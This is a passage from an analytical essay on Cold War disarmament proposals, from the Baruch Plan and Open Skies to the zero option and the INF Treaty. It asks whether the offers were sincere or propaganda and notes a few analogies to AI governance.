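Soviet diplomats attacked the plan's terms and the motive behind it. In July 1946 Gromyko told the commission that the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty and that no inspection could guarantee peace. He also objected to being told to accept the American plan or have no convention, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else."

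The complaint about sovereignty was partly about who would be in charge. At the end of 1946, the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow would hardly have seen an authority answering to such a majority as neutral. The Soviets also had some reason to fear that inspectors would change their society. John McCloy, who served on Acheson's committee, had suggested that the plan might be a way to open up Russia. Acheson discouraged the idea, arguing that atomic control couldn't settle the larger quarrel with the Soviet Union.

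Cables between Molotov and Stalin, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), show how the Soviet position changed that autumn. On October 12 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Moscow that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On November 7 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out control, and asked to add a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. The change looks more like a response to criticism than a real acceptance of inspection, since it would have placed the inspectors under a body where the Soviet Union had a veto.

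In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Holloway's history of the programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes how Soviet scientists got their first reactor running in Moscow in December 1946, as the commission was finishing its report. They also had a description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them at Los Alamos. The knowledge that the United States was offering to release in stages was therefore worth less to Moscow than Washington supposed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than American estimates, which had ranged from five to 25 years.

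Soviet complaints about the Baruch Plan had a basis in fact, even though the Soviet Union had its own bomb programme. The plan's order of steps would have let the United States keep its bombs during the transition. But a government determined to build its own bomb would have made the same complaints, so they are weak evidence of whether better terms would have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept.

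### Could any plan have worked?

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his. Gromyko was speaking from memory and guessing at another man's thoughts, but the date of Stalin's order supports him. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They point to conflicting interests around the world, very different expectations, and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. They also warn that historians have had far less Soviet material than American.

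Other writers think the Americans missed chances. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War until September 1945, wanted to bring the Soviets into atomic development soon after the war, before suspicion hardened. Truman's government reached an agreement with Britain and Canada first. Joseph Lieberman, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on, suggested that the Soviets might have been more flexible about foreign inspectors if the Americans had accepted a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. Wu replies that nobody can prove or disprove this. Bernhard Bechhoefer, another historian of the talks, argued that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviets reject the plan over an issue that had little to do with atomic control.

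The Soviet Union softened its terms slightly in 1947. It proposed that the control agency make some decisions by majority vote, and it accepted periodic inspection of plants that states had declared. But it still refused to let inspectors live permanently in the country, and it offered almost nothing on hidden plants, which a cheating state would use. A better American offer might have narrowed the disagreement or made a Soviet refusal harder to defend, but there is very little evidence that Stalin would have accepted an offer that stopped his bomb programme.

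American officials differed on whether Moscow would refuse, and their expectations changed over time. Lilienthal's board drafted its proposal on the assumption of Soviet good faith, though its members had few illusions about Russia. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it once had. Wu found that American planners spent very little time on what Moscow could accept, perhaps because they thought their atomic monopoly would last long enough for them to get their own terms. In Bechhoefer's account, the United States had demobilised so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance would have left it "naked".

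Even if the Americans expected a refusal, the consultants at least seem to have wanted an agreement. But by 1947 the American offer was close to one that its own government would have been alarmed to see accepted, and such an offer is weak evidence of sincerity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning, and cites one who concludes that the Soviets refused because they saw the plan as an attempt to cement an American advantage. The Soviets did see it that way, but this can't explain their bomb programme, which began before the plan existed.

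### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies on July 21, 1955, at a summit with Soviet, British and French leaders in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Each could then see whether the other was massing forces for a surprise attack. The plan did not cover the design of nuclear weapons or require either country to give any up.

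Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected Open Skies over refreshments on the evening it was proposed. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded his objections that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments as they were or even allow them to grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war he would have given a great many roubles for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. All three had a point, because a photograph of an airfield can show that no attack is coming but can also help a bomber crew find its target.

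American records differ on what Khrushchev thought of Eisenhower's motives. Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Khrushchev was convinced the President was sincere. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows Eisenhower telling his advisers a week later that Khrushchev had called the offer impractical and mainly propaganda. Khrushchev may have said both, or may only have been polite. His objection to the terms didn't depend on Eisenhower's motives, because the photographs would have been just as useful to American bombers if the offer was sincere.

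The secret discussion in Washington suggests that the Open Skies offer was both sincere and convenient. Secretary of State Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat it as a propaganda stunt and to wait at least a month before criticising the Soviets for not accepting. Eisenhower had told Khrushchev that he would accept the Soviet inspection plan of May 10 if Khrushchev accepted his. Yet Dulles was pleased that the summit had put the Soviet Union on the defensive, and that his delegation had quietly kept a Soviet proposal to ban the bomb out of the final instructions to foreign ministers.

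Each government wanted to inspect what it feared most. The Soviet plan would have put observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to detect armies on the move, which made sense for a country that Germany had invaded 14 years earlier. Eisenhower thought the plan would take too many inspectors, and concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. The Americans worried more about a sudden air attack, which cameras were better suited to detect. Some Americans disliked Open Skies too. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their supposedly peaceful flights.

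### What inspection gives away

Equal inspection rights can give two countries very unequal amounts of new information. Suppose the Soviet Union already knew where 90 percent of American military sites were, and the United States knew where 40 percent of the Soviet ones were. Complete aerial photography would reveal the remaining 10 percent to Moscow and the remaining 60 percent to Washington. These figures are invented, but the United States did have more to learn. A Soviet officer could learn a great deal about the United States from maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, while the Soviet Union kept foreigners out of much of its territory and published very little about its forces.

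Secrecy also protected the Soviet Union by hiding its weakness. Because it had fewer weapons, it had more to lose than the United States from an accurate count. At an air show that same July, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same few heavy bombers past the crowd more than once, and American analysts overestimated the fleet. Photographs of every airfield would have exposed the bluff and shown the Americans where to strike.

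Khrushchev was right that the United States badly wanted the pictures. Eisenhower had approved a secret high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, in 1954. It first flew within days of the Geneva summit, and in July 1956 it began photographing the Soviet Union without permission. Eisenhower's argument also held up. The photographs helped persuade him that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than his air force feared, which strengthened his case against a larger American build-up.

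The Open Skies offer also had a gap that favoured the United States, because it covered only the two countries' own territory and many American bombers could fly from bases in allied countries. In October 1955 Washington proposed extending the flights to other countries to include its overseas bases, but Moscow still refused. The extension would have made the coverage fairer, but it didn't change how much each side had to hide. Inspectors of AI computing would face a similar difficulty, since access that lets them check what a data centre is doing could also expose how a company trains its models.

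States gave up less by being open once secrecy had stopped working. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and Soviet satellites soon did the same over the United States. By 1992, when NATO members and former Soviet-bloc states signed a treaty allowing observation flights, there was much less left for aircraft to reveal.

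## The 1981 zero option and other offers to trade planned weapons for deployed ones

On November 18, 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel 572 missiles that the United States was still developing if the Soviet Union would scrap about 600 that it had already deployed. The offer became known as the zero option because it would have left both countries with no land-based intermediate-range missiles, which could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. The Soviet Union led in this class of weapon and the United States was trying to catch up, but Moscow still took the offer as a bid for American superiority.

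These offers are hard to judge because the two sides give up different kinds of things. A deployed missile is already a threat, while a planned one may come late, in smaller numbers or never, though it can still frighten a rival who believes it is coming. One way to compare them is to list what each side would give up and keep, add it up, and then repeat the count using the other side's rules.

### The ledger

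In August 1981, the Soviet Union had 252 launchers for the SS-20, its newest missile, and was building sites for another 81, according to a NATO assessment that da Rin (1981) circulated in *High Level Group Reports*. The SS-20 was mobile and accurate and carried three warheads. The Soviet Union also had about 350 older SS-4s and SS-5s with one warhead each, for a total of about 600 launchers and 1,106 warheads. That is close to the 1,100 warheads in Reagan's speech, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Association's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013). The United States had no such missiles in Europe. It planned to begin deploying 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead, in late 1983.

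*U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons* (Gellner, 1982), a study for the US Congress, set out the rival counts. The last two columns here show those counts minus the missiles that the zero option would have removed.

| What the ledger includes | NATO before | Soviet before | NATO after | Soviet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles in place | 0 | about 600 | 0 | 0 |
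| The same, plus planned American missiles | 572 | about 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Missiles in place, plus British and French ones | 162 | about 600 | 162 | 0 |
| Missiles and aircraft, Soviet count | 986 | 975 | 986 | 479 |
| Missiles and aircraft, American count | 560 | 3,825 | 560 | about 3,225 |

The zero option would have turned near equality into a two-to-one NATO advantage according to the Soviet count, but would only have reduced the Soviet advantage from almost seven to one to a little under six to one according to the American count.

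Both governments chose counting rules that suited them. The American total for the Soviet Union included 2,700 fighter-bombers, and without them the ratio falls to two to one. Gellner noted that Washington seemed to count every Soviet fighter-bomber of certain nuclear-capable models, but left out its own F-16s and many of its carrier aircraft. The Soviet count left out all Soviet fighter-bombers and some of the SS-20s in Asia.

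Britain and France were American allies, and all 162 of their missiles could reach Soviet territory. Both countries said the missiles were strategic weapons and belonged in a different category, and Washington refused to negotiate over other countries' forces. Moscow had accepted that argument in the 1979 SALT II treaty, which limited long-range weapons, but Britain and France were now planning to add many more warheads. Gellner thought that any agreement based on equal security would eventually have to account for British and French weapons.

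The missiles in Asia were a further difficulty. Roughly 100 SS-20s faced China, and another 100 in western Siberia could be aimed at either China or Europe. China had perhaps 100 or more missiles that could hit the Soviet Union, and it would have kept them all. American officials answered that the SS-20 was mobile, so Moscow could move the Asian missiles back within range of Europe. Gellner pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to bombers based in the United States, since they routinely flew across the Atlantic.

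### From peace banners to American policy

NATO had decided on the new missiles on December 12, 1979. Its members feared that the SS-20 would let Moscow intimidate Western Europe now that the Soviet Union could match the United States in long-range weapons. They agreed to deploy the 572 missiles in five countries and, at the same time, to seek a deal limiting such missiles on both sides. In their guidelines for the talks, they acknowledged that zero was a possible outcome but assumed that some missiles would remain. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* calls it a paradox that governments had formally concluded they needed the missiles yet lacked the will to rule out an agreement that would cancel them.

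Meanwhile, large crowds in Western Europe were protesting against the deployment. On the evening of Reagan's speech, Richard Burt of the State Department told the peace activist Mary Kaldor that the government had taken the idea from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20." Wittner tells the story in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* and adds that Reagan timed the speech to reach a European audience.

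Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, pressed for the zero option and extended it to the SS-20s in Asia. Secretary of State Alexander Haig and Burt wanted a smaller trade, in which the Soviets would keep some SS-20s and NATO would deploy enough missiles to match the warheads on them. According to Time, Reagan liked the simplicity of the zero option and thought the Soviets deserved a penalty for having moved ahead. Haig objected that the offer wasn't negotiable and would make people suspect that the United States was using the talks as cover for a build-up.

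### Did its backers want a refusal?

Strobe Talbott, a Time journalist, made that suspicion famous in *Deadly Gambits* (1984), which portrayed Pentagon officials as hoping for a stalemate. Papers released since then support much of it. CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a memorandum written eight days before the speech, records a general consensus that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable and in the American interest. The political aims of keeping allied governments behind the deployment and persuading the public to blame Soviet stubbornness for the lack of a deal therefore came first. Later, Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency called the offer "a formula for stalemate", and Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said he knew at first hand that some of its designers expected the Soviets to reject it.

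An October memorandum that Allen sent to senior officials before they discussed the offer (*National Security Planning Group Meeting*, 1981) is more revealing because its author defended the offer both as a tactic and on its merits. He wrote that a long stalemate would help the deployment most, provided it came from a Soviet refusal of an attractive American proposal. But he also called zero the right position, morally and militarily, and gave reasonable practical grounds for it. Pentagon studies had found that only a limit close to zero would greatly reduce the threat to NATO. A complete ban would also be easier to check than a ceiling, under which the Soviets could hide spare missiles for the launchers they kept. His great fear was that the Soviets would offer to cut 250 SS-20s to 150, which would look generous and might persuade the allies to drop their own missiles, leaving NATO with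 none.

Weinberger and Perle later maintained that they had meant the offer seriously. Weinberger had at first opposed it because, Perle recalled, he feared the Soviets would accept, so he can't have thought acceptance impossible. Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation, defended zero as a clear opening position. Paul Warnke, a prominent advocate of arms control, thought the Soviets feared the new missiles enough to agree to something close to zero.

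According to the CIA memorandum, Perle expected the allies to refuse the missiles in the end and thought the programme made little military sense. If so, he was offering to trade away weapons that he neither valued much nor expected to arrive. He was therefore giving up little, but his views also fit poorly with the usual story that he wanted a Soviet refusal in order to get the missiles deployed.

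Most of the planners probably expected Moscow to refuse, and some hoped it would. Very few would have been alarmed if it had accepted, because the deal would have removed 600 Soviet missiles in exchange for a troubled American programme. Since the United States stood to gain either way, Moscow could infer little about American motives from the offer. It could have learned more from how Washington treated a serious compromise, and one came up within eight months.

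### Counteroffers and the walk in the woods

The Soviet news agency TASS immediately called the proposal a "mere propaganda ploy" that would leave the Soviet Union defenceless, according to *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call*, a newspaper report from the time. NATO governments welcomed the proposal. In February 1982 TASS offered what it called a real zero, with no medium-range or battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe. Failing that, it proposed that each side cut its medium-range missiles and aircraft to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990.

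The second offer was as lopsided as Reagan's. By the Soviet count, British and French forces came to about 250, which would have left the United States about 50 aircraft and missiles in total, while the Soviet Union could have kept 300 SS-20s. Brezhnev had also proposed that both sides stop deploying during the talks. In 1981 that would have left more than 200 SS-20s in place, with no American missiles to match them. In March 1982 he announced a Soviet freeze, limited to the European part of the country, which the White House called "neither unilateral nor a moratorium".

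On July 16, 1982, Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the mountains near Geneva and worked out a compromise that neither had authority to offer. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would carry 225 warheads, three on each SS-20, and the American launchers would carry 300 cruise missiles, four on each launcher. The United States would give up the Pershing II. The Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90, each side would limit its medium-range aircraft in Europe to 150, and British and French forces would not be counted.

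The walk in the woods, as it became known, was a more even trade than either public offer. Moscow would have scrapped most of the SS-20s facing Europe and dropped its claim about the British and French missiles. Washington would have deployed 300 of its 464 cruise missiles and given up the Pershing II, which worried the Soviets most because it could reach its target in about eight minutes, while a cruise missile flew no faster than an airliner. Reagan's advisers split, and he objected to giving up his fast missiles while the Soviets kept theirs. In September Kvitsinsky brought back a refusal from Moscow as well. Because both governments rejected the deal, it is hard to blame the deadlock on only one of them.

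Both sides moved a little in 1983. The United States proposed that each side have the same number of warheads, at any level up to 572, and its negotiators suggested figures from 50 to 450. Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, offered to keep only about 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe, with 420 warheads to match the British and French total. *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (Staples 1988), the US arms control agency's account, points out that every Soviet version still left the United States with no missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out on November 23, as the first American missiles arrived.

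### Why Gorbachev accepted zero

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Reagan nearly agreed to remove these missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. But Gorbachev insisted that any deal include limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. He dropped that condition in February 1987. By July he had agreed to eliminate the missiles in Asia as well as Europe, along with shorter-range missiles, including the new SS-23, which his military wanted to keep.

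Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. National Security Archive (2019) gives the numbers that each side destroyed:

| | Intermediate range | Shorter range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

Gorbachev had given way on nearly every point his predecessors had disputed. The treaty left out British and French missiles, aircraft and China. In return he got rid of the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles, which by then had been deployed. West Germany also promised to scrap its 72 older Pershings, whose warheads were under American control.

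American officials put the result down to pressure. Staples' account credits "US persistence and Alliance solidarity", though the agency was judging its own side's work. The missiles certainly mattered. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet leaders saw them as the most threatening American weapons because of their short flight time, and that the Soviet military therefore backed the treaty, despite strong opposition to including the shorter-range missiles. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's summary of White House minutes, American officials also believed that the Pershing was the missile that frightened Moscow.

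But the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by expanding its own force. In the year after the walkout, it began building more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year since 1977. By January 1985 it had at least 396 launchers, up from 252 when Reagan made his offer. Pressure may have brought the Soviets back to negotiations, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev gave up so much more than his predecessors had.

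A change in Soviet thinking explains this better. Gorbachev offered deeper inspection than the Americans were ready for, and he wanted to go on to halve long-range weapons and cut conventional forces in Europe by a quarter. His unilateral troop cuts a year later also fit this explanation. Private Soviet records support it too, though they also show less lofty motives. The day before the Politburo agreed to separate the missiles from the other issues, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev gave him a memorandum recommending the move. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major initiative could produce an agreement before he left office. He added that it would repair the damage that new Soviet nuclear tests were about to do to Moscow's image in Europe. He also implied that the concessions wouldn't harm Soviet security, which a Soviet official could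 hardly have written to Brezhnev about the SS-20s.

The Soviet economy was also under strain. The NATO assessment of 1981 put Soviet defence spending at 12 to 14 percent of national output and projected that it could reach 15 percent by 1985 as growth slowed. But Moscow had already paid for the missiles it scrapped in 1987, so the treaty saved relatively little. Economic strain better explains Gorbachev's wider programme, since armies cost far more than a few hundred missiles. It can't explain the timing by itself, because Western analysts already foresaw the strain in the same year that Brezhnev refused.

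War on the Rocks credits Reagan's ambition, Nitze's skill and Gorbachev's wish to reduce or eliminate nuclear weapons. The deployment gave the United States something to trade, and Gorbachev's outlook made him willing to accept an unequal trade. It is impossible to know whether he would have scrapped the SS-20s without any American missiles in Europe, because he never faced that choice.

When Moscow finally accepted the offer, West European leaders worried about losing the missiles, and Weinberger wanted to keep some with non-nuclear warheads. Reagan overruled him and signed the treaty. This is good evidence that Reagan had meant the offer, but much weaker evidence about the sincerity of the officials who drafted it, several of whom had left by then.

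### Two offers aimed at heavy missiles

The zero option had a precedent in March 1977, when Cyrus Vance, President Carter's Secretary of State, took a plan for deep cuts to Moscow. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed in 1974 on a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for each side. Vance proposed lowering it to between 1,800 and 2,000, and cutting the largest Soviet land-based missiles from 308 to 150. The United States had no modern missile of that size to give up, so it would instead have cancelled the MX, a large missile still in development. The plan also capped land-based missiles with multiple warheads at 550, the number the United States already had. Brezhnev rejected the plan within days, partly because it reopened a bargain he thought he had already made. According to the October 1981 memorandum, Carter's mistake was to abandon the plan after only six weeks.

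Reagan's opening proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), in May 1982, sought cuts in the same weapons. Each side would keep 5,000 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, with no more than 2,500 of them on land. The United States had roughly 2,150 on land and was already under that limit, whereas the Soviet Union had more than 5,000 and would have had to scrap over half. The Americans would have made heavy cuts to their sea-based warheads, but they left bombers and cruise missiles, where they were stronger, for a later stage. This time they did not offer to cancel the MX.

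In both cases, the two sides had equally serious arguments. The Americans argued that large, accurate land-based missiles are the best weapons for a first strike and are themselves tempting targets. The Soviets argued that these missiles were the core of their force and that the proposals barely touched the American equivalents. As with the zero option, a later Soviet government accepted much of the substance. The START treaty of 1991 limited the Soviet Union to 154 heavy missiles, almost Vance's figure, but as part of a much broader bargain.

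### When a plan is a fair thing to trade

To a rival, cancelling a planned weapon is worth the harm the weapon would do if deployed, multiplied by the chance of deployment. Suppose that the American missiles would reduce Soviet security by 60 units and that scrapping the Soviet Union's own missiles would reduce it by 40. The Soviets should accept the trade only if the chance of deployment is above two-thirds. At 50 percent, the cancellation is worth 30 and they should refuse. Once the American missiles are in place, removing them is worth the full 60. A government could therefore refuse the zero option in 1981 and accept it in 1987 even if it had changed its mind only about whether the missiles would be deployed.

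In 1981 there was some reason to doubt that NATO's planned missiles would be deployed. The Netherlands had put off its decision, Belgium was unwilling to announce that it would take part, and the West German chancellor was under heavy pressure from his own party. The October memorandum described only Britain as reliably going ahead, and its author admitted that nobody could expect the Soviets to dismantle real missiles in exchange for "paper airplanes". A rival can also influence whether planned weapons are deployed. Moscow had good reason to delay a deal and encourage the opposition in Western Europe, because each government that pulled out would have given it part of what Reagan was offering without any Soviet concession in return.

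Refusing to count plans at all would be unfair in the other direction, because it would reward whoever deployed first. Brezhnev's moratorium would have had this effect. NATO's missiles had a better claim to be counted than most plans, since NATO had settled on a number, a date and host countries two years before the offer, for its own military reasons. A weapon invented for the negotiations would deserve much less weight. Similarly, an AI company's offer to cancel a training run in exchange for a rival withdrawing a working model is worth more if the company has already bought the chips and electricity.

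The planned weapons also have to stay cancelled, because a country can resume work on a shelved design, while replacing scrapped missiles takes years. Nitze told the Senate in March 1982 that the American proposal would also ban production and testing, and the 1987 treaty did so for both sides.

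## Why Western governments read Soviet disarmament campaigns as propaganda

Western governments had been calling Soviet disarmament proposals propaganda for more than 50 years when TASS said the same of the zero option. They called a burst of such proposals a "peace offensive", meaning a campaign aimed more at public opinion than at agreement. They often had good evidence that Moscow organised and paid for these campaigns. That evidence doesn't settle whether Moscow would have kept the agreements it asked for, because a government can pay for petitions in favour of a treaty it really wants.

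### Litvinov's plan and the Stockholm Appeal

In November 1927 Maxim Litvinov, the deputy Soviet foreign minister, told a League of Nations commission in Geneva that every country should abolish its army, navy and air force, within a year if possible and otherwise within four. When the other delegates rejected this the next spring, he proposed partial cuts that would halve the largest armies. Lord Cushendun, the British delegate, questioned Soviet motives and asked whether Moscow would also stop encouraging civil wars abroad. Winston Churchill mocked the disarmament talks with a fable about zoo animals, in which the bear wants to ban teeth and horns but allow hugging. The joke rested on a serious objection, that a country with a huge population would be strong in a world without weapons.

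Communist documents soon supported the sceptics' view. In 1928 the Communist International, Moscow's organisation of foreign Communist parties, told its members to use the Soviet proposals to win sympathisers and discredit pacifism, and made clear that it expected capitalist governments to refuse. Meanwhile the Red Army was secretly letting Germany train pilots and tank crews on Soviet soil. But the Soviet Union was weak and afraid of war, and it would have gained from cuts to stronger armies. Litvinov's second plan could have served that interest, but nobody found out whether he meant it.

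In March 1950 a Communist-led peace committee meeting in Stockholm demanded a ban on atomic weapons and declared that the first government to use them would be a war criminal. Organisers claimed about 500 million signatures, including those of nearly all Soviet adults. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only seven months earlier, so the appeal's demands would mainly have constrained the United States, which relied on its bombs to offset the Soviet army. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, called the appeal a propaganda trick. The committee's movement became the World Peace Council later that year, and in 1989 the council acknowledged that most of its money came from the Soviet Union.

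Acheson was right about who stood behind the appeal, but in 1951 his government went further and prosecuted the historian W. E. B. Du Bois as an unregistered foreign agent. Du Bois's small organisation had circulated the petition in the United States. The judge acquitted him because prosecutors hadn't shown that the organisation was acting for a foreign principal.

### The offer of May 10, 1955

The Soviet plan of May 10, 1955 accepted so much of what the West had been asking for that the French delegate said it looked too good to be true. It adopted Western figures for troop limits, under which the United States, the Soviet Union and China would each cut their forces to between 1 and 1.5 million, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. A ban on nuclear weapons would start only after three-quarters of those cuts. The plan also offered ground inspectors, though Eisenhower thought there were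 too many of them.

Western officials had some reason for caution. *The Decade Under Khrushchev 1954-1964* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US arms control agency, describes Soviet policy as oscillating in the months before the Soviet plan. The plan also required countries to close their foreign bases, and the American magazine *Commonweal* objected that the latest Russian proposals would deprive the West of the advanced air bases that had so far deterred an attack. The Soviet government certainly wanted an audience as well as an agreement. A 12-page pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), gave New York readers the full text of the plan under headings that promised the end of the Cold War.

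Even so, the three Western powers privately agreed before the Geneva summit that the plan was an advance. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues from declassified American documents that the two sides were close on the main terms and that the United States did not want an agreement. He describes the talks as a game of Deadlock, in which at least one side would rather both arm than both disarm, and no reassurance from the other will change that. Reassurance and inspection can help in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side would rather both disarm than both arm but is tempted to cheat.

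Evangelista's sources include memoranda from June 1955 by the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reagan's officials refused in 1982 to release much of the Secretary's memorandum, and Evangelista got the full text only in 1989. Eisenhower also approved an official finding in June 1955 that a halt to hydrogen bomb tests would be against American interests unless it was part of a comprehensive, safeguarded agreement. That September, the American delegation put a reservation on all its earlier positions, including those the Soviets had just accepted.

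This is strong evidence about Washington but much weaker evidence about Moscow. The Soviet plan acknowledged that inspectors might not find hidden bombs, and Khrushchev might have backed out once inspectors arrived. Still, Americans who called the offer a bluff were in a poor position to know, since their government didn't want to test it.

### Khrushchev's four-year plan and the neutron bomb

On September 18, 1959, Khrushchev told the United Nations General Assembly that all countries should disband their armed forces within four years. The proposal resembled Litvinov's and had a similar weakness, because inspectors would get full access only when disarmament was complete. Western officials treated it as a slogan but found it awkward to oppose, and that November the United States joined every other UN member in endorsing the goal. Khrushchev also listed smaller steps he would accept instead,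 such as a zone without nuclear weapons in central Europe. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by a third, a reduction he wanted even though he probably didn't expect the rest of the world to disarm.

The campaign against the neutron bomb, in 1977 and 1978, had a much narrower aim. The weapon was a small warhead that released more of its energy as radiation, which would kill tank crews with less blast damage to nearby towns. The Soviet side had far more tanks in Europe, so it would have given up little under Brezhnev's offer that both sides renounce the weapon. The FBI later testified that the Soviets had used the American Communist Party to campaign against the bomb. But many West Europeans disliked it without Soviet prompting, because it was designed for use in their own countries. President Carter put off production in April 1978, when West Germany was unwilling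 to be the only continental country to host the weapon.

### Did the nuclear freeze serve Moscow?

The American freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. According to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*, it grew out of fear of nuclear war and opposed Reagan's arms build-up and strategy. Barron's Reader's Digest article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, instead described the freeze as a Soviet campaign to secure military superiority.

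In November 1982, Reagan told reporters that most supporters of the freeze were sincere, but that foreign agents had helped to "instigate" and "create" the movement, according to papers in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). He also argued that Moscow liked the freeze because the Soviets were ahead. A trailing state usually makes this argument when the leading state calls for restraint, and Washington now saw itself as trailing. According to a television report that White House staff kept on file, most experts thought the two sides were roughly balanced, in which case a freeze would have preserved very little advantage for either.

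The best evidence for Soviet involvement came from Edward O'Malley, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence, who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 1982. He said the KGB had secretly sent money to the American Communist Party. The US Peace Council, the American branch of the World Peace Council, had party members in its key posts and had helped plan a demonstration in New York on June 12. KGB officers had also asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan protests and hand out leaflets. But O'Malley put the crowd at about 500,000 and said he would not credit the turnout to any of these groups.

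Edward Boland, the committee's chairman, concluded that the hearings gave no evidence that the Soviets "direct, manage or manipulate" the freeze movement. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that no intelligence agency had ever suggested that the Soviets were behind it. A Wall Street Journal editorial in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983) disputed Boland's view, arguing that Communists had helped to steer the protest toward American weapons and away from the Soviet build-up and the occupation of Afghanistan. That may be partly true, but Americans also had a reason to direct their protest at their own government, because they could vote it out.

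In the same folder, a National Security Council aide defended Reagan's "careful and limited statement that there is influence". O'Malley's testimony supports the claim of influence, but Reagan had said that foreign agents helped to create the movement, and nothing O'Malley described comes close to showing that. The KGB would have wanted to help a popular campaign against American missiles whether its organisers were Soviet agents or independent, so the KGB's interest in the freeze is poor evidence of what the organisers wanted.

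The State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) reported that NATO's planned missiles in Europe were still the main target of Soviet influence operations that September. Treating Soviet statements as propaganda protected Washington from manipulation, but some of the alarm behind them was real. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* summarises a declassified review which found that American intelligence in 1983 and 1984 gave too little weight to signs that Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and misread Kremlin statements as propaganda.

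### Gorbachev's test moratorium

On July 29, 1985, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on August 6, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington, called this a political move by a government that had already finished its tests for 1985 (*The Nuclear Test Resolution*). Reagan refused to join because, he said, the United States still had to do tests that the Soviets had completed (The Press, *Moscow calls again for test pause*, 1985). But he had also said that a halt would be fine "when we've completed ours" (The Press, *Reagan not ready yet*, 1985), so he was proposing to stop only after finishing his own tests, as he accused Gorbachev of doing.

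Gorbachev extended the moratorium repeatedly and didn't allow tests again until February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than 20. If the moratorium had only been timed to follow a busy series of Soviet tests, the Soviet Union should have resumed testing once its weapons designers needed to. Stopping for five months after such a series requires little sacrifice, but each extension requires more, so the later months were better evidence of sincerity than the first announcement.

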